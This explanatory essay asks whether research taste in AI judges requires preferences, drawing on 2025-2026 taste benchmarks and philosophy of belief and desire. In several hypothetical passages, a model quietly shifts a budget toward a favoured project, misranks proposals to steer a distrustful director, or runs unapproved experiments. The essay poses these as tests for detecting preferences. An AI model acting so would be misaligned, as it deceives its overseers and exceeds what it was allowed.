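# Whether research taste and evaluative judgment require an AI to have preferences

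## What research taste is, and what it would mean to have preferences

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. Scientists often use the phrase when describing one another. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to measure research taste in language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI research agents, because the models now do much of the work after someone has chosen a problem. These measurements raise the philosophical question of whether judging what is worth doing requires wanting something, or whether accurate beliefs about what other people value could be enough.

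Suppose a team builds defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Their defence scores well on their own tests, but new kinds of attack get through in real use. Three colleagues each write a proposal. The first is to add every attack that customers have reported to the tests, the second is to train another model to invent new attacks, and the third is to study what happens inside the defended model when an unfamiliar attack succeeds. The team asks a language model what is wrong with each proposal, which to fund first, and which might lead to important results. The model answers that the larger test set will be out of date within months, that the attack-inventing model should come first because two people could finish it in the time available, and that the study of the defended model has the weakest plan but the best chance of changing how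 people build defences.

The proposals are invented, but a question very like this puzzle appears in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of judgment about AI safety research (work on preventing harm from AI systems). It is an example of the prompts from which a model wrote the benchmark's proposals. Ten safety researchers scored these proposals from 1 to 5, three at a time, ranked them and wrote comments. The models under test only had to pick the better of two proposals or score one alone. Both groups used a rubric that told them to think like a mentor choosing four-month projects for two people with a fixed computing budget. A 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, and a 1 meant typical language-model output. The rubric is a supplied standard, meaning that its measure of what counts as good comes from a user, a designer or a community and not from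 the system doing the judging.

### Critique, priority and promise

Discussions of research taste usually refer to *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming recalled joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on, and finally he asked why, if their work was not important, they were doing it at Bell Labs. He did not consider time travel, teleportation or antigravity important problems, even though solving any of them would guarantee a Nobel Prize, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. He thought the best scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way to attack one of them.

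Recent definitions keep the core of this idea. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) credits Hamming with the idea of taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any open-ended decision with no obvious way to find the right answer, and separates strategic taste (which mountain to climb) from tactical taste (how to climb it). *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the ability to propose good ideas as part of taste. The narrower sense, judging ideas regardless of who had them, is the one that matters for the question of preferences. It contains three acts, which the prompt-injection team asked for all at once.

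Critique means finding what is wrong with a proposal. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a basic form of it, whether a model can tell that an idea is methodologically unsound before anyone spends time and computing power on it. Much of critique is description. Whether a plan has a control group, for example, doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Critique involves evaluative judgment, a verdict that something is good, bad, better or worth doing, when the critic decides how much a fault matters. That decision depends largely on the standard being applied. The rubric in *TASTE* told raters to penalise an idea that merely repeats a well-known public paper, but to forgive a poor choice of dataset, since the researchers could fix that along the way.

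Prioritising means deciding what comes first when money and time are short. It always involves comparing ideas, and it can put an excellent idea last because nobody can afford it. Judging promise is closer to forecasting. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the task is to predict which of two ideas for a given research goal will perform better on a benchmark.

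Kanke's design separates forecasting from prioritising, which can easily look like the same skill. Each AI agent proposed five small experiments, gave the probability that each would pass a threshold set in advance, and ranked the five by how much each was worth pursuing. An experiment that is sure to pass gets a probability near one but ranks near the bottom, because running it would teach nothing.

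All these studies also need a standard for judging the answers, and the standards differ. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, go furthest in refusing to call any answer correct.

| Study | What the model does | What the study compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Picks the better of two safety proposals | The choice of an experienced researcher who felt confident after discussing it |
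| Tong and colleagues | Picks the paper that will draw more citations | Citation counts |
| Zhong and colleagues | Writes proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025 | Papers the same field published in 2026 |
| Trehan and Chopra | Picks a project's next direction | The direction its authors recommended, as a reference point only |
| Kanke | Proposes, forecasts and ranks experiments | The results of running them, and ratings of their value by three AI models |

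Only Kanke's forecasts are tested directly against what happens in the world. The rest of the right-hand column records what people chose, wrote or cited, or what other models rated as valuable. Tong and colleagues defend relying on such judgments by citing Hume for the view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Kant for the view that taste involves considering how others might judge. If they are right, an AI could have taste by tracking a community's verdict. Trehan and Chopra are warier of using citations as that verdict, as Tong and colleagues do. They argue that citations reflect the visibility of authors, the prestige of venues and network effects more than the quality of the research.

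### Belief and desire

A belief-like state represents how things are and is supposed to change when the evidence does, whereas a desire-like state moves a system to bring something about. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Suppose the model in the opening case has an internal state representing that two people could finish the attack-inventing project in four months. If the team mentions that one of the two is leaving, that state should change. A desire-like state in favour of the project would instead push the model to get the project done, perhaps by looking for a replacement.

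Human judges draw on both beliefs and desires, and Baig and colleagues have some evidence on the mixture. They recorded pairs of researchers discussing why they had scored the same proposals differently, and used a language model to sort the causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know the relevant earlier work. In another 23% the researchers had different empirical expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. So about half of the disagreement concerned matters of fact. In a further 21% the researchers valued a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty differently, or weighed these against each other differently. Even these cases did not purely reflect desires, since calling a project tractable is partly a forecast.

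It doesn't follow that the factual half needs beliefs and the remaining fifth needs desires. How a given researcher weighs novelty against tractability is itself a fact, and a model could learn that weighting and apply it without having one of its own. People also don't always act on their own verdicts. Dave McCall, one of Hamming's chemists, told him months later that he had thought all summer about the important problems in his field and found it well worthwhile, but had not changed his research. McCall may still have wanted to act on his verdict but wanted other things more.

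### Four things that "the AI has preferences" can mean

An as-if preference is a consistent ordering that an observer can infer from a system's choices, whatever produces them. A spreadsheet that sorts proposals by cost has an as-if preference for cheap research. Trehan and Chopra tested language models for something similar. From 19 recent machine-learning papers, they built 80 questions, each giving a project's goal, its results so far and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and a plausible one borrowed from a similar paper. They asked each question twice, with the options swapped. When a model chose the borrowed step both times, they counted a "stable divergence" from the authors, which happened in 15% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the model. A full ordering requires more than consistency under a swap. A model that picks A over B and B over C must also pick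 A over C, which the study did not measure.

A system can also represent other people's preferences. Tong and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this, using about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date. The model learned to predict which paper in each pair had received more citations. They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all the years after publication, which depends on what other people will do. Like a weather forecaster predicting rain, a model can predict this accurately without having a stake in the outcome.

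Trehan and Chopra's study allows a comparison of these two senses. For all 169 stable divergences, they also asked the models which direction the project's researchers would be more likely to choose. If the original answers had expressed a model's own ranking, separate from its picture of what researchers do, many of them should have flipped, but most did not. Across this and three other rewordings, the models kept on average between 67% and 81% of their divergent choices, and most of the rest became inconsistent rather than switching to the researchers' choice. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were partial exceptions, reversing more often when asked to predict than under the other rewordings. The models may have been predicting researchers' choices all along, and predicting them badly, or a single ranking may determine their answers to both questions, and their choices alone cannot show which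 explanation is right.

A model may also have an aim that lasts only for the task. If it rereads the rubric, compares the proposals again and corrects its score, it is at least behaving as if it were trying to answer accurately. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if a person produced such replies we would take them to want to give cooperative responses, and he asks whether the same is true of a language model. If it is, the aim is desire-like but neutral between the proposals, because wanting the right answer doesn't involve wanting it to favour a particular project. Kanke's experiment shows that the task may require little more than this aim. The agents knew that all five experiments would run whatever their rank, so an agent that wanted to see one of them carried out had no reason to rank it higher.

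In the demanding sense, a preference is a standing one: it is the system's own, lasts across tasks and moves the system to act as well as answer. The model in the opening case would show a sign of one if, asked a week later to draft the team's budget, it quietly shifted money towards the attack-inventing project. Some developers try to produce something similar on purpose. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing whether an agent has a distinct research taste or just follows the leaderboard and the other agents. The agent is then told to adopt a taste, write it into its own prompt and keep it after the next failed experiment. The example given is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before it was widely recognised. Such a taste behaves like a standing preference while the project runs, because it persists and guides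 action. But it is doubtful that the taste is the agent's own, since it began as somebody's instruction and is stored as a line of text that anyone could delete.

One judge can have a different preference in each of the four senses. Consider a bookseller who loves poetry and finds crime novels tedious. Her orders show a strong as-if preference for crime. They are good orders because she has an excellent representation of her customers' preferences. While she fills in the order form, she aims to get the quantities right. The outcome she wants for its own sake is that more people read poetry, which her orders don't reveal. Whether she prefers crime novels depends on which sense we mean, and the same is true of a model that ranks one proposal above another.

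### Consciousness, and what hangs on the answer

None of this requires settling whether an AI system is conscious. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this view allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes, and that it differs sharply from views on which attitudes presuppose consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look beyond patterns in behaviour for internal representations together with dispositions to act, which can also be investigated without a theory of experience. However, some theories of desire tie wanting to pleasure and displeasure, and anyone who holds one of them will think that a system without feelings cannot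 have a standing preference, however it behaves. Even then, the system could still have preferences in the other three senses.

The practical question is whether people could build an AI research colleague that has judgment but no goals of its own. For some purposes, a representation of other people's preferences would clearly be enough. Baig and colleagues expect that models which predict expert judgments well could stand in for researchers' feedback, and that job doesn't require the model to have preferences. A standing preference could even make the model less useful, because people couldn't tell how much its ranking reflected its own goals rather than the proposals' merits. But if good taste requires such preferences, anyone who hands research decisions to a capable AI hands them to a system with its own goals. Laboratories had not gone far in handing over these decisions by 2026, when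 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a risk assessment. Kanke reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four leading laboratories it examined relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Hamming offers the doubters their best support, but his claim is about solving problems. He said that scientists who do not become committed to a problem seldom produce first-class work, and that emotional commitment is apparently a necessary condition. He explained that a mind immersed in one problem day after day keeps working on it unconsciously, and the answer turns up one morning. This does not show that a person needs the same commitment to decide which of three proposals by other people deserves funding.

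## How a belief is told apart from a desire

To decide whether an AI needs desires in order to judge research, we need a way to tell desires from beliefs. Philosophers usually begin with a story from *Intention* (1957) by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't fix it. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and he should correct it.

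Anscombe also pointed out that the list has the same relation to the purchases whether the man wrote it himself to express his intention or his wife gave it to him as an order. So the story distinguishes instructions from records, but it can't be used to determine whose instructions they are. A language model that ranks proposals by somebody else's rubric is like the man shopping from his wife's list.

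*Against representations with two directions of fit* notes that Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit", and her story concerned intentions and orders rather than desires. Mark Platts extended the contrast to desires in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He wrote, without endorsing the idea, that beliefs should change to fit the world, while the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. The "crudely" is needed because a false belief always has something wrong with it, but if somebody wants to commit a murder out of curiosity, nothing is wrong with a world in which the murder never happens. This makes it hard to find one sense of "should" that works for both beliefs and desires.

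### Smith's version and its problems

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, distinguished beliefs from desires by what they tend to do rather than what they should do. Let p stand for any statement, such as "the project has funding". A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive that perception and to dispose the person to make p true.

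Smith uses this distinction to argue that a belief alone cannot move anyone to act. His argument is that having a reason that moves you means having a goal, a goal is a state that the world must fit, and only desires are states of that kind. If Smith is right, a system with only belief-like states could know which proposal was best but would not act on that knowledge, even by reporting it.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object to the role of perception in Smith's account. Facts don't change a person's beliefs until the person takes them in, so Smith needs a mental state that does this. That state can't be a belief, or he would be using belief to explain belief. A perception that merely has the content that p is false avoids this circularity, since a person can regard it as an illusion. But such a perception often has no effect on belief.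 Experienced drivers seem to see puddles ahead on a hot, dry road and have no tendency to think the road is wet. Requiring the person to take the perception as evidence doesn't help, because taking something as evidence already involves believing that it supports a conclusion.

Their examples show the test failing for both beliefs and desires. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. By Smith's test, he doesn't believe that it won't rain but only wishes it. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then switches to another team. By Smith's test, she never wanted the 49ers to win, although she plainly did while she supported them.

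Suppose a model that ranks research proposals drops its favourite after learning that early results are poor. It may have believed that the project was promising and corrected that belief, or it may be like Sue, favouring whatever seems to be winning. If it keeps its ranking despite the poor results, it may be attached to the project, or it may be as stubborn as Fred.

Lloyd Humberstone, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), looked for the difference in a person's intentions about her own beliefs and wants. Writing B for believing and W for wanting, he proposed:

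- belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- desire: Intend(p / Wp)

On Humberstone's account, someone who believes p intends not to believe it, given that p is false, while someone who wants p intends p to come about, given that she wants it. So the believer aims to fit the belief to the facts, and the person with the desire aims to fit the facts to the desire. But people don't always intend to satisfy their desires. A smoker who wishes she had no craving for cigarettes may want one and intend not to have it. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was too strong a word but didn't supply a better one. The account is also circular, because an intention is itself a desire-like state. If it were right, a system without any desire-like states could have no beliefs either.

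Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, finds a problem for Humberstone like the standard one for Smith, and goes back to explaining the difference between belief and desire by norms. Sobel and Copp doubt that any repair like this works. They agree that beliefs and desires answer to different norms, but argue that something about the two states must explain why. Just as murder is wrong because of facts about the killing, beliefs should track the world because they are already the sort of state that can. They conclude that direction of fit may be only a useful metaphor, but leave room for the view that beliefs and desires differ in many roles, including which inferences they take part in and how they change a person's overall state of mind. For an AI, this suggests looking at several roles together, since any one can mislead.

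### States that describe and direct

Some states may both describe the world and direct action. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts with a shopping list, which directs someone who shops from it but describes what is in the bag when used as an inventory. She proposes that some representations do both at once, and names them after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. One of her examples is the honeybee's dance. A bee that follows the dance acquires a single inner representation that both represents where the nectar is and guides its flight, so it needn't infer where to go from a separate belief and desire. A reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score outputs, may be an artificial example, since its scores both predict what people prefer and steer another model's training.

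Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that, given the rest of this theory of representation, every representation would both describe and direct, which removes one of the main reasons for introducing the category. *Against representations with two directions of fit* makes a more general objection. Suppose a shopping list includes bananas and the basket contains none. If both the list and the basket should change to remove the mismatch, one person crosses out the bananas while another buys some, and the two still don't match, so both must change again, and so on forever.

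The regress arises only if the state is both belief-like and desire-like about the same thing. Huw Price pointed out in 1989 that a belief that p might also be a desire that q, and many philosophers now accept this possibility. The bee's representation seems to be an example, since it describes where the nectar is and directs where the bee flies. An AI judge, a language model that scores, compares or criticises work, might have a similar internal state. The state could be belief-like about the proposals, representing that the attack-inventing project best fits the rubric, and desire-like about the answer, making the model write that project's name first. It would affect what the model writes without being a desire that anyone carry out the project.

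### What makes something a desire

Direction of fit describes at most one feature of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make some, enjoys the thought of having it, keeps thinking about it and judges that having it would be good. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential, so an AI could have desires according to one theory but not another.

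On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. The reference to belief keeps the theory from counting a woman who stutters as wanting to stutter, or a language model that habitually recommends larger datasets as wanting larger datasets. It also lets us predict how a desire would affect behavior when circumstances change. Suppose the model that ranked the three prompt-injection proposals learns that the team's director distrusts it and always funds whichever proposal the model ranks last. If the model wants the attack-inventing project to go ahead, it now has a reason to rank that project last. If it aims only to answer correctly, it will keep the project at the top.

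Even this version may count some beliefs as desires. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and becomes so nervous that he serves that way. His belief causes the double fault, but he doesn't want it. Similarly, a language model continuing the log of an agent that has failed five times might write a sixth failure because it predicts one. Some philosophers therefore count a state as a desire only if producing the action is its function, not merely its effect. For an AI, we would then have to ask what role the state acquired in training, as well as what it does now.

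Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, observe that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially motivations, and have rarely defended the assumption in detail. On a rival view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, desire is a positive evaluation. In the simplest form of this view, to desire something is to believe that it is good. On this view, an AI that believed a proposal was good would want it, so an AI judge could not have evaluative beliefs without desires.

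David Lewis argued that this simple form conflicts with standard decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. For example, someone thinks there is an even chance that a project will get funding and, independently, an even chance that funding it would be good. She then learns that at least one of the two is true, which raises her confidence that funding it would be good to two-thirds. When she learns that the project got the money, her confidence falls back to one-half, because the funding by itself accounts for the earlier information. If her desire were just this belief, it would have weakened too. But decision theory measures how much she wants the project to get funding by how well she expects things to go if it does. That calculation already assumes the funding, so news of the funding can't change the result. Several philosophers have replied by reformulating the theory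 or by questioning whether decision theory captures desire at all. If Lewis is right, a belief that something is good and a desire for it should respond differently to the same news, and an experimenter could look for that difference.

Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the argument by identifying desire with an appearance of goodness instead of a belief in it. They compare this appearance to a complex perception, like seeing that a man looks like Mikhail Gorbachev. You can believe that something is good without its seeming good to you, just as you can believe a stranger is someone's brother without seeing a likeness. On this view, an AI that judged a project good would not want it unless the project also seemed good to it, and it is hard to say what would show this in a language model. Rats are a problem for both forms of the theory, because they seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem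 to represent anything as good. Language models raise the opposite problem, because they use the vocabulary of goodness fluently but it is doubtful whether they have desires.

Timothy Schroeder bases his theory of desire on neuroscience rather than on reflection about the concept. He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions and feelings that go with desire, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning. In his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning. In Nora's case, representing that she has tea strengthens whatever led her to get it. The theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days, which many philosophers find hard to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory depends on desire being a natural kind, meaning that science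 discovers its nature and that it might lack the features we usually associate with it.

On Schroeder's theory, a system that desires something has to represent that thing and use the representation to drive its own learning. Engineers already train AI systems by strengthening whatever led to a reward, but that alone doesn't meet this requirement. Often a separate program computes the reward, and the model's parameters have stopped changing by the time anyone asks it to rank proposals, so it isn't learning when it makes its judgments. Perhaps the training setup as a whole had something like a desire, and the finished model has only the habits that training left behind. A system that kept learning from its own assessments of its results would have a better claim to having desires.

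Holistic theories count a state as a desire if it has enough of the typical effects of desire, often without saying what counts as enough. An AI that persistently pursued an end and kept noticing reasons in its favour, but took no pleasure in achieving it, would be a borderline case of desire.

### Can anything have beliefs without desires?

Some philosophers would say that an AI with beliefs and no desires is impossible. Many accounts define desire by what Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, calls its job of collaborating with belief to produce action, and belief seems to depend on desire too. Suppose the model tells the team to start with the attack-inventing project. Its answer is evidence that it believes this project should come first if it aims to answer truthfully, but suggests that it believes the opposite if it aims to mislead them. If it has no aims, the answer gives no reason to ascribe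 any belief to it. For an interpretationist, who ascribes beliefs only to make sense of behaviour, a system without desires has no beliefs. Millikan makes a related argument that a representation which only describes the world is of no ultimate use unless it combines with a representation of a goal.

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) argues that minds don't depend on behaviour in this way. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures that have beliefs and feelings about the weather but no disposition to do anything about it or anything else. He thinks some people who have lost their dispositions to act through neurological injury might be real examples. If such creatures are possible, a belief can exist without any behaviour for it to explain, and the argument for ascribing beliefs and desires together loses its main premise. An interpretationist will answer that we find the Weather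 Watchers easy to imagine only because Strawson has already told us what they think.

The Weather Watchers have desires as well as beliefs, however. Some weather pleases them and some doesn't, and Strawson says they want the weather that would please them. He separates desire from action to tie it to feeling. He also holds that beliefs, like desires, require consciousness, so his view doesn't support the idea that an unfeeling AI could have beliefs. If we also took away the Weather Watchers' pleasure and displeasure to remove their desires, it would no longer be obvious that they believed anything.

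Things can represent the world in a weaker sense without wanting anything. *Against representations with two directions of fit* contrasts a speed indicator, whose reading should match the car's speed, with a speed-limit sign, which the car's speed should match. Neither has any aims, and they differ because people use them differently. A language model's ranking could be a description, like the speed indicator's reading, and the aims could belong to the team that reads it. The team could then use the ranking without settling whether the model also has beliefs.

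If the argument for ascribing beliefs and desires together is sound, it shows only that a believer must want something, not that it must want the things it evaluates. For an AI judge, an aim to answer accurately could be enough, as long as the aim belonged to the judge and not merely to its users. Ward (2026) suggests that a directive state of this kind should help explain how a system reaches an outcome even though conditions vary, and that its contribution should not depend on any particular piece of behaviour. Ward concludes that we should ascribe such states much more sparingly. A model that reads a proposal once and prints a score gives little sign of an aim to be accurate, while an agent that notices a missing budget, asks for it, rechecks the rubric and changes its score gives more.

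That agent's aim would count as a desire on the action-based theory, but on a pleasure-based theory it would count only if the agent also took some pleasure in getting things right. The aim may carry some risk, since an agent that cared enough about being right might run unapproved experiments. But it is neutral between the proposals, so a critic needs more than the link between belief and desire to show that a good judge must favour one of them.

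### Tests for a preference

Since no single feature separates beliefs from desires in every case, the best evidence comes from asking several questions about the same judgment.

1. What makes the state change? A belief-like verdict should respond to evidence about a proposal's merits and stay the same when only the consequences of giving the verdict change. An experimenter could tell the model that its ranking will decide the funding, and then that nobody will act on it. If the order changes, something other than its view of the merits is affecting the answer. How quickly the model gives up a verdict is weaker evidence, as Fred and Sue show.

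2. Does it move the system to act? A habit of giving one kind of answer isn't enough. A desire for a project should show itself through whatever means are available, such as drafting its plan, finding it extra computing time or arguing against its rivals. If one route closes, the system should try another.

3. Does it survive a change of task? Nora's lasting wish to know what tea is available to her explains why a new tin in her boyfriend's kitchen catches her eye. A standing preference for a project should likewise affect work that has nothing to do with choosing projects, such as a summary of the field for newcomers. Beliefs last too, so persistence counts as evidence of a preference only if the state also pushes the system towards some outcome.

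4. Does it follow when someone substitutes a different person's standard? The team could replace its rubric with one from a funder who wants only safe, incremental work. If the ranking changes to match, it probably came from the supplied standard, like the purchases of a shopper who has been handed a new list. If the old order persists, the model may have a preference of its own, or it may have misunderstood the new rubric. Asking it to predict the funder's choice helps to tell these apart, and Trehan and Chopra did something similar when they asked models what a project's researchers would choose. A model that predicts the funder's choice correctly, and still ranks its old favourite first when told to apply the funder's rubric, gives much better evidence of a preference of its own.

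## Whether judging something good involves wanting it

The tests above assume that a judge can call a research proposal good without wanting anyone to carry it out. Many philosophers deny this. If they are right, a model that sincerely ranks the attack-inventing project first wants someone to carry it out, and nobody could build a good judge that has no preferences.

The simplest way to argue that judging something good involves wanting it is to adopt non-cognitivism, the view that evaluative judgments are not beliefs. On its plainest version, judging that knowledge is good is just wanting people to have knowledge. Cognitivists hold that evaluative judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false like beliefs about the weather.

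### The argument from motivation

People often try to get what they think is good, and non-cognitivists can easily explain why. *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?* (Gregory 2017) gives their argument in three lines. "Normative judgments" here are views about what is good, right or justified, including views about what somebody ought to do.

- Normative judgments can motivate.
- Only desires can motivate.
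- So normative judgments are desires.

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the claim that only desires can motivate. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, defends it with a story about a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. An opponent of Hume will say that this belief moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you were moved by a cold desire, to hire the best candidate, rather than a warm one, like the desire to have Neiss as a colleague. An AI could therefore want something, in Lewis's sense, without any enthusiasm. The cold desire is for the best candidate to win, whoever that is, so an AI with the same desire about research proposals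 would have no favourite until it had judged them.

The claim that normative judgments can motivate is a form of motivational internalism, the view that judgment and motivation are inherently connected. Some internalists hold that anyone who judges that she ought to do something is at least slightly motivated to do it. That seems false, since an apathetic person can see clearly what she ought to do and have no motivation to do it. Others hold only that the judgment normally, or in a rational person, comes with the motivation. This is easier to accept, but it doesn't establish the non-cognitivist's conclusion, because a separate desire to do whatever one ought might explain why the two go together. In Gregory's version, normative judgments have the power to motivate, and they can have it even when they motivate nobody, just as water can quench thirst even when nobody drinks it.

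Even if the argument works, it can't show that a language model wants anything. It implies only that when a model prints "fund this one first," either the model has the desire or the sentence doesn't express an evaluative judgment. A non-cognitivist who looked for the desire and didn't find it would conclude that the sentence doesn't express such a judgment, and the team could keep using the ranking as before.

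### Calling something good without wanting it

R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, described that second possibility in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He thought that to call something good is normally to commend it, and that sincere commendation guides the speaker's choices. He also recognised an "inverted commas" use, in which the speaker only means that certain people call the thing good. For example, a hotel clerk who finds opera tedious can tell a guest which of this week's productions is the good one. On Hare's account, the clerk is reporting other people's evaluations without making his own. A model that has learned from thousands of researchers' comparisons might likewise give accurate and useful verdicts that describe the researchers' taste without exercising any taste of its own.

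The clerk doesn't have much in common with most expert judges, though. In "Good and Evil" (1956), Peter Geach pointed out that "good" works like "small" and unlike "red". A red car is both red and a car, but a small elephant is small only for an elephant. Similarly, a good knife is good as a knife, and someone who knows what knives are for can tell which ones are good. Geach allowed that a person who wants a knife will normally choose a good one, but people who don't want a knife can still tell which ones are good. In "Goodness and Choice" (1961), Philippa Foot argued against Hare that the standards for a good knife don't depend on what the speaker is ready to choose. An actor who needs a knife for a stabbing scene should pick one that cuts badly, and he can still call it a bad knife.

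The person who judges knives isn't just repeating other people's opinions, since she can be right that every buyer in the shop has chosen badly. She can also judge a knife without wanting it. Her way of judging is probably the best model for an AI that reviews research.

A judge can call a knife good without wanting it, because the concept of a knife includes its purpose. The rubric in *TASTE* likewise describes a kind of thing with a purpose, a short project for a small team, so a judge can say whether a proposal is a good one. Importance is harder to judge because researchers disagree about what research is ultimately for, and somebody has to settle that first. Hare could reasonably insist that settling it involves commendation, and therefore wanting, but the people who write the rubric can do that wanting instead of the judge.

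Gregory's own objection to the argument from motivation starts from judgments about other people. Jane judges that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present. That judgment alone doesn't motivate her to do anything. If she also thinks she ought to help others do their duty, she may go shopping with him, but then her judgment about herself motivates her. The gap between judgment and motivation is clearer if Jane is an egoist who thinks everyone ought to look after only their own interests. She may conclude that Jeff ought to exploit her, and believe she could get him to do so by anonymously sending him the works of Ayn Rand. She has no inclination to send the books, and nobody would call that weakness of will.

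One of non-cognitivists' two main replies is that judging others involves being disposed to blame them. Gregory answers that this looks plausible only for morality. Jane can think it would be prudent for Jeff to buy new running shoes without caring whether he does, or whether anyone tells him off if he doesn't. Even in morality, a society of utilitarians could have firm views about right and wrong while regarding blame as counterproductive.

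The other reply comes from Allan Gibbard, who treats Jane's judgment as something like a conditional desire about what to do in Jeff's place. This fits the way people give advice by saying "if I were you". Gregory objects that a boy can think girls shouldn't have short hair without having imagined himself as a girl. He also points out that we sometimes change people's minds about others by asking what they would think in the same position, which could hardly work if the two thoughts were the same. Gibbard's considered view is that the desire concerns what to do if one were actually the other person. Gregory finds this even less likely, because it would make ordinary judgments desires about something impossible.

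An AI reviewer is nearly always in Jane's position. When the team asks which proposal to fund, the model judges what the team ought to do. If Gregory is right, that judgment needn't be a desire. If Gibbard is right, it is a desire about what to do in the team's place, which gives the model no motive to interfere while the team holds the budget. If the team handed the model the budget, that desire could become an ordinary motive.

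Gregory shows that Jane can judge what Jeff ought to do and be indifferent to whether he does it. But his examples don't show that someone could sincerely think "it would be good if prompt injection stopped working" and be indifferent, since that judgment isn't about what any particular person ought to do. He also accepts that judgments of the form "I have reason to do this" can motivate, and suspects that they are desires. A model that chose its own experiments instead of reviewing other people's would be making judgments of that kind.

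### Confidence, importance and stability

Michael Smith, who proposed the test for beliefs that the Fred and Sue example defeated, offered a different argument in 2002. Evaluative judgments vary in three ways: how confident we are of them, how stable they are when we learn or reflect, and how much value they attribute to a thing. Reviewers for machine-learning conferences usually report two of these separately, giving a paper one score for quality and another for their confidence in that score. Someone might be sure that a larger test set would be slightly useful, but quite unsure whether studying the defended model would be enormously useful.

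A non-cognitivist can match two features of an evaluative judgment with features of desire. The strength of a desire corresponds to how much value the judgment attributes, and the stability of the desire corresponds to the stability of the judgment. But it is hard to find a feature of desire that corresponds to confidence. Smith adds that confidence affects motivation, because a rational person who thinks two options equally valuable will be more strongly moved towards the one she is surer about. So non-cognitivism may have trouble explaining even motivation, which was supposed to be its strong point.

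One reply is to explain confidence in terms of bets, as many philosophers do for ordinary beliefs. Suppose you must choose between getting a dollar if it rains tomorrow and getting fifty dollars if it doesn't. If you care only about the money and choose the dollar, you must be more than 98% sure that it will rain. A non-cognitivist can try the same with a bet on whether the study of the defended model is worth more than the attack-inventing project. But to take the bet, you have to understand the thought "if the study is worth more, I win a dollar", and you can have that thought without wanting the study to go ahead.

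This is an instance of the Frege–Geach problem, the difficulty of explaining complex evaluative thoughts as desires. Gregory gives the example of Jane's judgment that it is not the case that she ought to drink tea. This judgment is not a desire to drink tea, a desire not to, or the mere absence of a desire. Reviews often contain complex evaluative thoughts too, such as that if a project is worth doing, it is worth doing with a larger model. Gibbard and Simon Blackburn have developed detailed non-cognitivist answers to the problem, so the betting account isn't hopeless, but it depends on those answers succeeding.

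Bets are also a problem when the prizes are the things whose value is in question. A reviewer may think the study would be somewhat more valuable, but be much surer that the attack-inventing project is valuable at all, and so pick that project. If judging value is just a matter of how strongly she desires something, she has chosen against her stronger desire. The non-cognitivist can say that her confidence is a further desire to act on her desire for the attack-inventing project, and that the two together outweigh her stronger but less trusted desire for the study. Smith thinks this is arbitrary. It also makes her mind more complicated than necessary if her judgment is simply a belief, because beliefs already come with degrees of confidence.

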